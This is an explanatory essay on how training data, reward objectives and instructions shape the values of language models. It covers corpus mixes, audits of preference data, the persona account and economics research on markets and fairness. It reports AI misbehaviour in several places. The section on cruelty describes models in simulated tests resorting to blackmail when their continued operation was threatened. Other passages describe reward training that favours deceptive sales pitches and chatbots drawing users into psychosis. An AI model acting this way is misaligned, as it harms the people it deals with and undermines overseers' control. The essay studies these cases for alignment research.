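# How training data and commercial objectives shape the values of AI systems

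## How training gives a language model its values

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of it. Chatbots, coding agents and automated customer service run on these models. Their behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by programmers. A network starts with billions of random numbers, called weights, and an algorithm adjusts them over several stages of training until the network produces the sort of text its developers want. Through this process the model learns facts and grammar, and it also develops tendencies in what it recommends. If two models are asked a hundred questions about selling a faulty used car, one may recommend telling the buyer nearly every time, while the other mostly helps to hide the fault.

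Here, a model's values are stable tendencies in what it says it prefers and what it chooses, as far as surveys, scenarios, games and simulations can measure them. The word implies nothing about inner experience. Researchers disagree about where these tendencies come from. Some writers expect a system trained on the whole of human experience to care about what people care about, and a system trained on market data, or for market success, to become ruthless. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what developers train on and how each stage of training can change these tendencies.

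### From raw text to an assistant

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. The algorithm feeds the network a passage from a very large collection of text, the corpus, and compares the network's predicted probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one) with the token that actually came next. It then adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more likely. Over trillions of tokens, this lowers the average of −log p(next token | text so far). This objective does not favour honesty or kindness, so the resulting network, called a base model, will continue a swindler's letter as fluently as a sermon. If the corpus contains a thousand stories about someone who finds a wallet, the network learns how often the finder returns it, in what sort of story, and how each version is usually worded.

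*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full public account of the whole sequence. It describes a family of models, also called Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that released the data and the intermediate versions along with the finished models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger of the two sizes, pretraining and the stages that continue it took about 47 days, and turning the text predictor into an assistant took about nine.

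Midtraining continues the same text prediction on a much smaller set of documents, which developers select or produce for this stage. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens. Web pages made up a little over a quarter, code a fifth and mathematics nearly a fifth; the rest was question-and-answer text, worked reasoning, examples of following instructions, and scientific papers. More than half of the tokens came from datasets that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic, meaning that another model wrote or rewrote the text. For one of these datasets, the team had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, turn posts and comments from academic parts of Reddit into multiple-choice questions. This conversion preserves the facts in a thread but probably removes the way its members argued, joked or apologised.

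Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still learns to predict text, but from examples of requests and good answers. Other models write many of those answers, so an assistant learns how to respond partly from earlier assistants. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report by the chip company NVIDIA on its 550-billion-parameter model, names OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B as the source of one set of reasoning examples and another model, MiniMax 2.1, as the source of solutions to search problems. For safety training, NVIDIA used about 45,000 English examples and added about 15,000 machine translations in each of six languages. A model had written the answers in the English examples, following a set policy for each kind of request.

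Other post-training methods use comparisons. A person or another model looks at two answers and marks the better one. Direct preference optimisation, which the Olmo team used, adjusts the assistant directly on such pairs. The older method first trains a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a score r, such that the probability of a judge preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)). This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Reinforcement learning then has the assistant write its own answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can also come from a program that checks a mathematical result or runs a piece of code, and both Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra underwent reinforcement learning with scores of this kind.

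### What the text consists of

Web pages are still the staple of pretraining, though their share falls as training goes on. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* text from web crawls, some of it synthetic, accounts for about 49 per cent of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38 per cent of the last five trillion. The fall is much steeper in A.X K2, a model of August 2026. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), web text drops from 70 per cent of the planned mix in the first stage to 26 per cent in the second and about 10 per cent in the last. By then web text, code and academic papers together fill only a quarter of the mix. Instruction-style examples, science text and other categories fill the rest. (The last stage is also tiny, 0.14 trillion tokens against 6.4 trillion for the first.)

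A growing share of the web text used for training is written or rephrased by machines. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) states that the data firm DatologyAI generated more than eight trillion synthetic tokens for the 20-trillion-token training mix of Arcee's Trinity Large, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. Developers also share their sources. Around 70 per cent of the corpus for Motif 3, another model from August 2026, consists of data that NVIDIA had already released, according to *Motif 3* (2026). Models from different companies can therefore have trained on largely the same pages, and comparing such models reveals less about the effect of data than their separate origins would lead one to expect.

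English's share of the web depends on whether one counts sites or pages. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5 per cent of websites in August 2026, with Spanish next at 6.0 per cent. OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, counts pages and puts English at 20 per cent and Chinese at 19 per cent. Sites vary in their number of pages, so the two figures can both be right, but neither measures the share of training tokens. Common Crawl, the non-profit whose free web archive is a source for most open corpora, says its data "has always been biased towards English content". Developers correct for this only in part. NVIDIA lists eleven other languages in its multilingual data and Arcee's report lists fourteen, but neither list includes a language native to sub-Saharan Africa.

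The share of commercial pages is easier to measure because Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text by topic and format. After the usual removal of junk and duplicates, they classified every page with small classifiers that imitate a large model's judgements. They then checked how two popular quality filters change the proportions. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that look educational, and the DCLM filter keeps pages that resemble a reference collection, most of it conversations with GPT-4.

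| Format of page | Cleaned web text (%) | After FineWeb-Edu (%) | After DCLM filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| User reviews | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |

Product pages, spam and reviews make up about 16 per cent of the cleaned text, and about 5 per cent after either filter. These figures are rough because the product category includes university course descriptions, while many blogs and "top ten" lists that exist to sell something are counted elsewhere. Still, a developer who filters in the usual way removes most of the openly commercial web before training starts. Filtering also removes some writing about everyday life. Pages about family, friends and relationships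 make up 4.8 per cent of the cleaned text but only 1.3 per cent of what FineWeb-Edu keeps, while science and technology rises from 4.1 to 15.8 per cent. Ettinger and colleagues, who sorted their own web text into the same 24 topics, also sharply raised the share of science and software, because that improved test scores.

### An audit of preference data

Post-training data is much smaller, and researchers have examined some of it directly for values. In *Value Imprint*, a study from Purdue University, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) drew up seven families of values from journals of philosophy and of science and technology studies. Five annotators labelled 6,501 conversations from Anthropic's public preference dataset by hand, assigning one value to each. The team then trained a classifier on those labels and ran it over the full Anthropic dataset, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons and Alpaca GPT-4,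 a set of instructions with answers by GPT-4.

In the hand-labelled sample, information seeking (finding something out for immediate use) made up 37 per cent and wisdom and knowledge 31 per cent. The category for justice and human and animal rights was the smallest, at 3 per cent. The classifier found a similar imbalance in every dataset. Wisdom and knowledge accounted for 78 per cent of the WebGPT data, and justice and rights for 0.04 per cent. The corresponding figures were 67 and 0.17 per cent for Alpaca GPT-4, and 34 and 1.76 per cent for the preferred answers in the Anthropic data.

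It would be easy to conclude that the datasets teach models to prize information over justice. The numbers do not support that. The labels mostly follow the subject of a conversation: a question about which branch of the military has the most people counts as wisdom, and a question about how to buy a slave counts as justice and rights. An honest answer about flight times teaches something about honesty and gets no mark for it. More tellingly, the preferred and the rejected answers in the Anthropic data have practically the same profile, with wisdom at 33.8 and 33.7 per cent and justice at 1.76 per cent in both. A reward model learns from the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer, so shares that are equal on both sides reveal what people ask assistants about and very little about which way training pushes. (Alpaca GPT-4, as the study used it, has one answer per instruction and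 no comparison at all.)

The datasets contain so few conversations about rights that a reward model can learn little from them on the subject, so the assistant's conduct in such cases will depend more on what it learned in pretraining. Obi and colleagues also found answers marked as preferred that should not have been, including a flippant reply to a request for ways to make society worse for women. The datasets are now old, and Obi acknowledged in *Research shows AI datasets have human values blind spots* (The Next Web, 2025) that the companies might no longer use those versions.

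### Measuring values in the finished model

An audit of training data doesn't establish how a model will behave, so researchers also have to test the model. The simplest test is a survey, which has the great advantage that human answers already exist for comparison. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 55 items from the World Values Survey and compared its answers with data from 90 countries. The weakness of surveys, for models as for people, is that stated values may not match behavior. An answer that condemns bribery, for example, doesn't rule out taking part in it. Small changes in wording can also change a model's answer, so Pourdavood asked each item twice, once as a survey question and once as a request for advice.

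Scenarios go further by forcing a choice. Anthropic gave twelve leading models situations in which they could not easily satisfy two values at once, and measured how far the models disagreed. In one dilemma used in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. It can report them, or hide them and keep the drug available to patients. Since models often decline to choose, the researchers measured the probability that the model assigns to each option. But the choice has no real consequences, a capable model may recognise the test, and whoever writes the dilemma decides which option counts as the bad one. Minder and colleagues discarded some dilemmas because the options were labelled wrongly.

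In games, a model's choices have consequences, if only in points. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, in which case both get nothing. The results are numerical and easy to compare with decades of data on human play. But the training data includes textbooks that describe these games at length, so a generous offer may reflect the model's disposition or may only reproduce what a chapter on fairness would say. Simulations in which a model runs a small business for months of simulated time are closer to work that people would really delegate. However, they are slow and noisy, there may be only a handful of runs, and it can be hard to tell whether a model was dishonest or incompetent.

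A fifth approach studies real use instead of tests. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) extracted 3,307 distinct values from hundreds of thousands of conversations with Claude models. A follow-up of July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, condensed these to 339, labelled 309,815 conversations, and found four axes, such as warmth versus rigour, that together account for 15 per cent of the variation. The three models in the study differed only slightly compared with the variation between conversations, and none was more than about a quarter of a standard deviation from the overall average. Claude leaned towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and towards rigour in English and Russian, even after adjusting for task, topic and the values that users expressed. A Claude model did the labelling, which is a concern.

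Anthropic chose its training data but says it does not know what in that data produces the differences between languages. Experiments that change one part of training and hold the others fixed are therefore stronger evidence than observation alone.

### Many characters, one assistant

A base model can continue a sermon or a scam email equally well, yet the finished assistant mostly sounds like one person. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), gives the most developed explanation. All three work at Anthropic, and they say the idea is older than their essay.

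A network has to model people to predict text about them. Marks and colleagues gave a Claude base model the start of a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior post that he has secretly been after for months. The model continued the story with David facing a dilemma and writing a lukewarm reference. To write that, it needs some representation of what David wants and what he is prepared to do about it. The same is true for forum posters, politicians, villains in novels and fictional robots. Pretraining therefore produces many characters, or personas, each with its own traits and values. Minder and colleagues define a persona as whatever stays constant across one speaker's documents. For example, someone may write formally at work and casually to friends but have the same values in both settings.

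On this account, post-training works with characters the model has already learned to portray. Its examples all show a character labelled as the assistant, and each example is evidence about who that character is. Training on an answer y to a request x shifts the model towards the kind of character who would say y in reply to x. A patient, accurate answer makes patient and accurate characters more probable, along with whatever else such characters tend to believe and do. In a short version of the argument, Anthropic calls human-like behaviour the default, which developers get without aiming for it.

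Part of the evidence is behaviour that post-training is unlikely to have rewarded. When explaining why people crave sugar, a Claude model writes of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about concealing a secret goal, the model filled in the goal as making paperclips. That is the stock example of a runaway machine in writing about AI, and Anthropic is unlikely to have trained it into the model. Other evidence comes from inside the networks. Features that are active when a human in the training text flatters someone or keeps a secret will produce flattery or secrecy in the assistant when researchers switch them on. In another experiment, researchers trained a model only on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had never seen an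 example of Pangolin doing so.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the account covers. They set out two extreme pictures. In one, the network is a neutral engine and the assistant a person in the simulation that it runs; in the other, the network has aims of its own and merely plays the assistant. Neither seems established. The evidence above is strongest for habits that look borrowed from human text. It is weaker for what long reinforcement learning might build, because a reward can favour a way of acting that no character in the corpus ever displayed, and the essay leaves open how the picture will change as training does. As an account of where an assistant's values start from, though, it fits a lot of otherwise odd behaviour, and it makes the contents of the corpus matter for character as well as for knowledge. (Minder and colleagues add that the timing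 matters, since values they introduced from the first token went deeper than the same material introduced late.)

### How far a reward can move a model

When post-training takes the form of reinforcement learning, the selection among behaviours has a simple mathematical description. Developers who train an assistant against a reward model commonly subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because a model free to chase the score alone soon finds nonsense that happens to score well. The quantity to maximise is then

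average reward − β × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the outputs of the new model. The number β sets how expensive it is to move. To find the best compromise, take the derivative with respect to the probability of each output, under the condition that all probabilities sum to one. For every output, reward − β × log(new / old) must come to the same constant. Rearranged, that gives

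new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β).

Suppose a model writes sales pitches, and before reinforcement learning 95 per cent of them are honest and 5 per cent deceptive. The deceptive pitches sell slightly better and receive 0.2 more reward. The odds of deception start at 5 to 95, or about 0.053. If β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model, is 0.1, training multiplies these odds by exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.4. The new odds are 0.39, which means 28 per cent of pitches are deceptive. If β is 0.05 and the reward stays the same, the multiplier is exp(4), or about 55, and 74 per cent of pitches are deceptive.

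Now let the model start with 1 per cent deceptive pitches. The same two settings end at 7 per cent and 36 per cent.

| Deceptive pitches before training | After, with β = 0.1 | After, with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 74% |
| 1% | 7% | 36% |

Training data sets the initial probability of a behaviour, and the objective then shifts it. The new log-odds equal the old log-odds plus the reward advantage divided by β, the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. Reducing the starting model's rate of deception from 5 per cent to 1 per cent lowers the log-odds by 1.65. At β = 0.1, an extra reward of 0.165 for deception would cancel that reduction, and at β = 0.05 about 0.08 would be enough. A cleaner starting model therefore gives a fixed amount of protection, which a large enough reward or a small enough β can cancel. With no penalty (β = 0), the best solution puts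 all its probability on whatever scores highest, however rare it was at first. Some recent recipes for reasoning models set β to zero or close to it.

After real training, bad outputs can be rarer or more common than the formula predicts. The formula describes the end point of an ideal optimisation, and developers normally stop earlier. An output so rare that the model never produces it during training is never rewarded, so starting with a model that very rarely produces bad outputs can protect against them better than the formula implies. But the formula also treats each output separately, whereas a network uses the same weights for all of them. Rewarding one deceptive pitch may therefore make deception more likely where it isn't rewarded, as the persona account would predict.

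### Three things that people call commercial

Commercial data is text that people write for or about buying, selling and competing, such as the product pages that make up 11.5 per cent of the cleaned web text in Wettig and colleagues' study. In the formula, this data affects the old probabilities. A model trained on many sales pages has learned how sellers write, and perhaps what sort of people they are, but has not yet been rewarded for selling.

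A commercial objective is a training reward that serves as a proxy for market success. For instance, a developer might have a model write two pitches for the same product, show both to simulated customers and reinforce the one that sells better. The reward could also be based on clicks, time spent in an app or a thumbs-up from users. Such a reward can shift a model's values even if its training text was entirely wholesome. If deceptive pitches sell slightly better and the reward doesn't account for honesty, training reinforces deception even if the developer never intended or considered it.

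A profit instruction asks an already trained model to make money, such as by running a vending machine and ending the year with as much cash as possible. The instruction changes the text the model has to continue, and therefore which character would plausibly be speaking, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged. An order to maximise profit by any means fits a ruthless trader better than a scrupulous one, so a model that can play either may become more ruthless in that conversation and shift back in the next.

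Training data, rewards and instructions often influence a model together. For example, a company may fine-tune a model on its sales calls, reward it for closing deals and then instruct it to meet a target. If the model cheats a customer, the cheating alone is not enough to identify which of the three was responsible, and each needs a different fix. Rewriting the instruction takes a minute, but correcting a bad objective requires a new round of reinforcement learning, and fixing a problem that comes from the pretraining text may mean starting again with a different corpus.

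## The argument for training on all of human experience, and the objections

The hope that a broad corpus will produce a kind model and the fear that a commercial one will produce a ruthless model belong to the same argument. Its supporters rarely set it out in full, but it has roughly four steps:

1. A model acquires its values from its training data and its training objectives.
2. Market data and market rewards favour winning over caring.
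3. A system that learns from these alone will therefore be ruthless in competition.
4. The rest of human experience supplies the values that such a system lacks.

Caring, in this argument, means giving weight to how things turn out for somebody else, even when that has a cost.

Ben Goertzel, who has spent much of his career researching artificial general intelligence, comes closest to holding all four. In 2018 he wrote that much AI was about "spying, brainwashing, or killing", and he wants people to raise AI through care, education and science instead. His complaint is about the jobs AI does, so it bears more on objectives than on text, since a surveillance system trained on great literature would still be used to watch people.

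Other writers accept only parts of the argument. Those who want to rebuild the training corpus agree that values come from data and that better data would improve them, but most say little about markets. Sceptics tend to accept that data matters but deny that more human text would help.

### Proposals to change what models read

In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) object that developers build a text predictor first and add values afterwards, in post-training, which they compare to putting lipstick on a pig. A user can get such a model to abandon its values with a clever prompt, and well-meant fine-tuning can damage them. Aydin and colleagues would rather have values in the data from the first token, and they suggest rewriting the corpus to include them.

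The rewritten corpus would have a single first-person narrator. Before the text of *Moby Dick*, for example, the "I" would announce that today it is reading *Moby Dick*. The narrator would learn facts through experiences, such as a kind grandfather explaining forestry and talking about stewardship. In scripted dialogues, the narrator would be a pupil, a friend or a family member. The material would start with simple definitions of honesty, move on to historical cases of corruption, and end with hard dilemmas from journalism, medicine and law. Proponents hope that the narrator will become the model's default role, and that the model's knowledge and values will be so entangled that nobody can easily remove the values and keep the knowledge.

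Aydin and colleagues report no experiments, and they acknowledge several drawbacks. Somebody has to choose the values. Companies that build on a base model may want one they can adapt to any purpose. And since nobody could rewrite that much text by hand, existing models would have to do it, acting as teachers in a closed setting where no user tries to subvert them. Relying on existing models looks like the weak point. Everything the new model learned about human life would come from one narrator and, in effect, one author, an older assistant whose values came from the same post-training that Aydin and colleagues call superficial.

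In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), a group that includes staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, mainly object that safety work specifies what a model must not do but not what a good one would do. They want training data to include more examples of people helping each other and more of the world's ethical traditions, so that a model doesn't simply absorb "the median view of AI researchers in San Francisco". Models could write such text where it is scarce. They also want filters that can distinguish moral depth from mere politeness. No such filter is in general use, and existing filters may work against the group's aim, since the educational filter in Wettig and colleagues' study sharply reduced the share of pages about family and relationships.

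Laukkonen and colleagues want to start early because abilities such as moral reasoning and truthfulness take shape in pretraining, and earlier tendencies can resurface after post-training. They add that models with a written constitution resist this fairly well. They also come closer than Aydin and colleagues to the worry about markets. People may prefer flattery to truth, so a model that learns from their preferences can leave them worse off, and groups of AI agents sometimes compete to win by any means. But they propose better trading rules that reward cooperation and sharing information, rather than treating commerce itself as the problem.

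The most practical proposal, from *Pay people to create high quality alignment training data* by the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026), is for AI companies to hire scholars and moralists from many traditions to write out how they would reason through hard cases. Companies already pay professionals to produce data on using PowerPoint, and human writers would avoid the sameness of text by models. The post suggests perhaps two gigabytes, or roughly 330 million words, which would be enough for post-training and a separate test set. At 2,000 words a day, that would take about 700 person-years and cost some $70 million at $100,000 per person-year, which a leading AI company could afford. The post also suggests recording conversations in which adherents of different ethical positions play the assistant, which would be quicker than writing essays.

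These people all want to select from human experience, reframe it or add to it, rather than train on all of it. The claim that wider experience supplies the missing values therefore has two versions, one about breadth and one about careful choice. Evidence for one may have no bearing on the other, since a corpus could be very broad and still contain mostly unkind material.

### Trade and fairness

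Whether markets favour winning over caring is a much older question than AI. Montesquieu thought that commerce softened manners, while Marx expected it to bring out dishonesty. The case for commerce rests partly on simple arithmetic. Suppose that an honest sale earns a shop a profit h, a fraudulent one earns c, and a customer who has been cheated never returns. If honestly treated customers come back each time with probability δ, the shop can expect 1 / (1 − δ) sales to each of them, so honesty pays when

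h / (1 − δ) > c.

With h = 10 and c = 30, honesty is more profitable only if the probability that a customer returns is above two-thirds. A village baker easily meets that condition, but a stall outside a tourist attraction probably doesn't. Honesty is also less profitable if customers never notice the fraud.

The same condition applies to a training reward. A developer who scores each sales pitch separately in effect sets δ to zero, so cheating earns more reward whenever c is larger than h, even if the exercise imitates an honest market. But the text of real commerce comes largely from people who had to think about the next sale. Market data and market rewards may therefore push a model in different directions, though step 2 treats them as the same.

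An obvious reply is that a shop that is honest because honesty pays will cheat as soon as it doesn't. There is evidence that people, at least, keep the habit even when it doesn't pay. For *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, Henrich and colleagues (2010) had 2,148 people in 15 populations play games for a day's local wage. They included Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Samburu herders in Kenya and wage workers in Accra and Missouri. Players were anonymous and played each partner only once. In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other must accept the split, so a selfish player has no reason to give anything. The team also ran the ultimatum game, where the second player can refuse the split, and a game in which an onlooker can pay to fine an unfair divider.

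The researchers measured a community's market integration by the share of calories that households bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. This ranged from 0 among the Hadza to 100 per cent in Accra and Missouri. After adjustment for income, wealth, education and other differences, communities whose share was 20 percentage points higher offered about 2 to 3.4 percentage points more of the stake, depending on the game. In the dictator game, average offers ranged from 26 to 47 per cent of the stake, and market integration alone accounted for about half of the variation between populations.

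Two groups in Papua New Guinea, the Au and the Sursurunga, were exceptions, as they bought little food but still made fairly generous offers. The link could also run the other way, if fair-minded people take up trade more readily. In a popular article, *Do markets make us fair, trusting, and cooperative*, Henrich responds by citing a study by Devesh Rustagi of Oromo herders in Ethiopia. These groups can't easily move towards a market because customary rights tie them to their land. Those who lived nearer to one cooperated more with strangers.

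Trade seems to encourage fairness to strangers, which is not quite the same as caring. Henrich thinks that people in small-scale societies who make low offers are favouring their own families and networks over someone they don't know. *The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action* (2022), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reports an experiment with 543 people in 13 Greenland villages that is consistent with this. People who took part in markets behaved better towards anonymous others, while those who didn't made more moral decisions towards fellow villagers. An assistant that deals with millions of strangers might do well to learn the first kind of morality, but a supporter of step 4 could fairly say that it needs both.

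All these people learned by trading with partners who could walk away, whereas a language model only reads about trade. Enke (2023), in *Market exposure and human morality*, is more relevant here because he studied texts, namely summaries of the folklore of 943 pre-industrial societies. He counted concepts related to trade and money and compared them with concepts related to morality. A society one standard deviation higher on the market index scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on helping and sharing relative to selfishness, and 0.41 higher on trust. Guilt, shame and anger were also more prominent, as were universal values such as justice relative to loyalties such as family and homeland. The pattern held between neighbouring societies. However, Enke's method counts words without regard to context, so a tale that warns against trusting merchants adds to the score for trust. Folk tales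 about traders are also very different from product pages.

The critics of markets have slightly better evidence on competition than on trade. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked 45 research teams to each design an experiment on whether competition makes people behave worse, then ran all of them, with 18,123 participants in total. When all the teams' data were analysed the same way, competition worsened behaviour by an average of 0.086 standard deviations. This is a tiny effect. The average person who wasn't competing behaved better than about 53 per cent of those who were, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The true effect varied a lot between designs, with a standard deviation of about 0.17. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten.

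### Students of self-interest

Economics students are a closer comparison to a language model, since much of what sets them apart from other students is what they read. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) had students play a prisoner's dilemma for money. Each of the two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. Economics majors defected in 60.4 per cent of their choices and other students in 38.8 per cent. The gap was about 17 percentage points after adjusting for sex, age and the version of the game.

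The gap between economics students and other students nearly closed when players could promise to cooperate, even though nobody could enforce the promise. Economics students then defected 28.6 per cent of the time and the others 25.9 per cent. Whatever made the economics students defect, making a promise still affected their choices.

Economics could have made these students selfish, or selfish people could have chosen economics. Frank and colleagues had some evidence that teaching has an effect. Defection was less common among students in later years of study, except among economics students. They also asked students at the start and end of a semester whether they would return a lost envelope of cash or report a billing error in their favour. Answers became more cynical in a class whose teacher, a specialist in game theory and industrial organisation, dwelt on the prisoner's dilemma. They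 did not become more cynical in a class taught by a specialist on Maoist China, and they became slightly less cynical among astronomy students. The first class had only 48 students, and Frank and colleagues call their evidence on teaching weaker than their evidence that economists differ from other people.

Later work mostly favours selection. Quartz's *Economics is making us greedier* describes a Swiss study of over 28,000 students, in which 62 per cent of economics students had given at least once to help students in need, against 69 per cent of the rest. There was already a gap before their first lectures, when the figures were 71 and 75 per cent. Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Does studying economics make you selfish?*, tested students before and after a semester of economics and used a nutrition class for comparison. The effects on generosity and reciprocity were close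 to zero, according to the lead author's university in *Does studying economics make you more self-centred?* (2024). However, one semester is short, and these students had already taken some economics.

In a reply to critics, *Do Economists Make Bad Citizens?* (1996), Frank and colleagues conceded that classroom surveys and field experiments were ambiguous, and relied instead on an argument. Economics teaches that people are mainly self-interested, those who believe this expect others to defect, and people who expect defection nearly always defect. This argument is the part of the debate most worth applying to AI. If it holds for language models, the main concern is text that describes everyone as selfish, whether or not the text is commercial. A cynical essay on human nature might do harm even if a shop's returns policy does not. Researchers can settle whether such text causes selfish behavior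 more easily for models than for students, because a model doesn't choose its own training data.

### From competitive to ruthless

Step 3 is about a system that learns only from markets, and no developer builds a language model that way. Openly commercial pages are a small share of web text even before filtering. The nearest real examples are programs that bid in auctions or rank posts by expected clicks. A simple bidding program has no representation of the people it might hurt, so only its effects can be ruthless.

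Realistically, a model would be trained on a broad range of human experience and then with a commercial reward. The formula for reinforcement learning implies that a large enough reward can cancel the effect of the earlier training. *Four LLM loss functions, four flavors of LLM misalignment*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, makes the same distinction between imitation, which produces a model that roughly resembles its data, and reward training, which can produce a ruthless optimiser.

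The line is easy to cross, however. If developers fine-tune a second model on transcripts from a ruthless optimiser, the second model can become ruthless too, even though it never received a reward. Since models now write a good deal of the text that other models learn from, a bad commercial objective used to train one model could later affect others through their training data. This makes step 3 stronger than it first seems, because the harm would not require a corpus made up only of market text.

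### Cruelty in the human record

The problem with training on all of human experience is that it includes extortion, conquest and fraud. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) emphasize this problem most, in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*. They start from simulated tests in which many leading models resorted to blackmail when they faced conflicting goals or a threat to their continued operation. They think the models had learned correctly from what people wrote, whereas commentators treated the results as a malfunction.

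Sornette and colleagues use a theory by the anthropologist Alan Fiske, who sorts human relationships into sharing within a group, rank, balanced exchange between equals, and dealing at a price. Blackmail combines rank with price, because one side has power over the other and sells its silence. They therefore place it on a continuum with ultimatums in negotiation, unequal treaties, debt traps and take-it-or-leave-it contracts from a monopolist. A model trained on text about all of these can move from ordinary hard bargaining to blackmail in small steps. If so, adding history and politics to a commercial corpus might make blackmail more likely, because treaties and sanctions often involve coercion.

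The continuum between bargaining and blackmail is less smooth than Sornette and colleagues suggest. A shopkeeper who refuses to lower a price leaves the customer no worse off, whereas a blackmailer threatens to do harm unless the victim pays. Laws, novels and family arguments all rely on that difference, so a network that predicts them well has to represent it. Sornette and colleagues also accept that most human text is cooperative and that this makes models helpful by default, but they claim that coercion emerges when stakes are high and there are few ways out. On this account, training on a broad corpus gives models a decent default that may fail under pressure, which is a real gain but less than its supporters hoped for.

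Sornette and colleagues do not recommend leaving the cruelty out either. They compare a model trained on sanitised text to an immune system raised in sterile isolation, and say such a model would be unprepared for the cases where judgement matters most. Aydin and colleagues offer a way to keep the material without endorsing it. In one of their sample passages, the narrator reads about the life of a scientist who falsified data and reflects on how one lie required more lies. This seems the best reply to the objection about cruelty, though it works only if a model learns the narrator's reflection as well as the fraud.

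Sornette and colleagues raise the harder question of which morality a model should learn, since Confucian, utilitarian and Christian ethics disagree. Hiring thinkers from many traditions adds their disagreements to the training data, so a model can learn how serious people argue about a case. But this doesn't determine what the model should do when a user needs an answer.

### Knowing what care is

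Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject step 4 altogether. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would wipe out humanity, and its online supplement addresses the hope that human data will prevent this. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, they agree that such data makes human concepts more prominent in a model. They think this improves the odds of good values, but not by enough, because caring in exactly the right way remains "a narrow target". They compare it to a million monkeys at typewriters, which are astronomically more likely to produce one act of *Hamlet*, with the typos corrected, than the complete works of Shakespeare, but will still never produce even the one act.

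*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* argues mainly that the most effective way for a network to predict anger will not involve becoming angry first. People predict an angry friend partly by letting themselves feel a little anger, which works well because human brains are alike. But a network starts with nothing in common with the millions of different people it has to predict. By the same reasoning, a model can describe kindness perfectly without being kind. The paper also cites chatbots that have drawn mentally unwell users deeper into psychosis, even though their training data surely included warnings against doing so.

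Viteri argues in *Nature < Nurture for AIs* that for a sufficiently capable system, the training data and procedure matter more than the architecture, so something like a human childhood could produce something like a human mind. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version objected by proposing to raise a rock in a loving family: "Oops, it just sits there." The underlying problem is that experiences change a network only through a rule that turns them into losses or rewards, and a loving environment doesn't supply that rule.

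The evidence on personas that Marks and colleagues collected supports a better reply. If a network uses the same internal features to represent a trait in human text and to act on it as the assistant, as it seems to with flattery, then learning about kindness is at least a start on behaving kindly. Whether the model also feels kind may not matter much to anyone else, as long as it keeps behaving well. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that it won't. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* they compare training to evolution, which shaped people to pass on their genes and did so quite successfully until they invented birth control. A character that governs a model's behaviour today might likewise stop governing it once the model has options that its training never covered.

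Reading may also be the wrong kind of experience. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has called for AI that cares about people more than about itself, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) considers how a machine might learn this. The paper treats the other person's experience as the test of whether an act was caring, above any of the many sources from which people learn care. That variety of sources seems to favour a broad corpus, but a corpus that describes many ways of comforting someone can't correct the model when the person it is comforting feels worse.

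### What would count as evidence

The claim that values come from data and objectives is the easiest to test. Researchers can train copies of a model that differ only in their corpus, or only in their reward, and give them choices unlike anything in training. Differences in those choices that remain after identical post-training would support the claim. The claim would be weaker if post-training removed the differences, or if copies trained on the same data from different random starting weights differed just as much.

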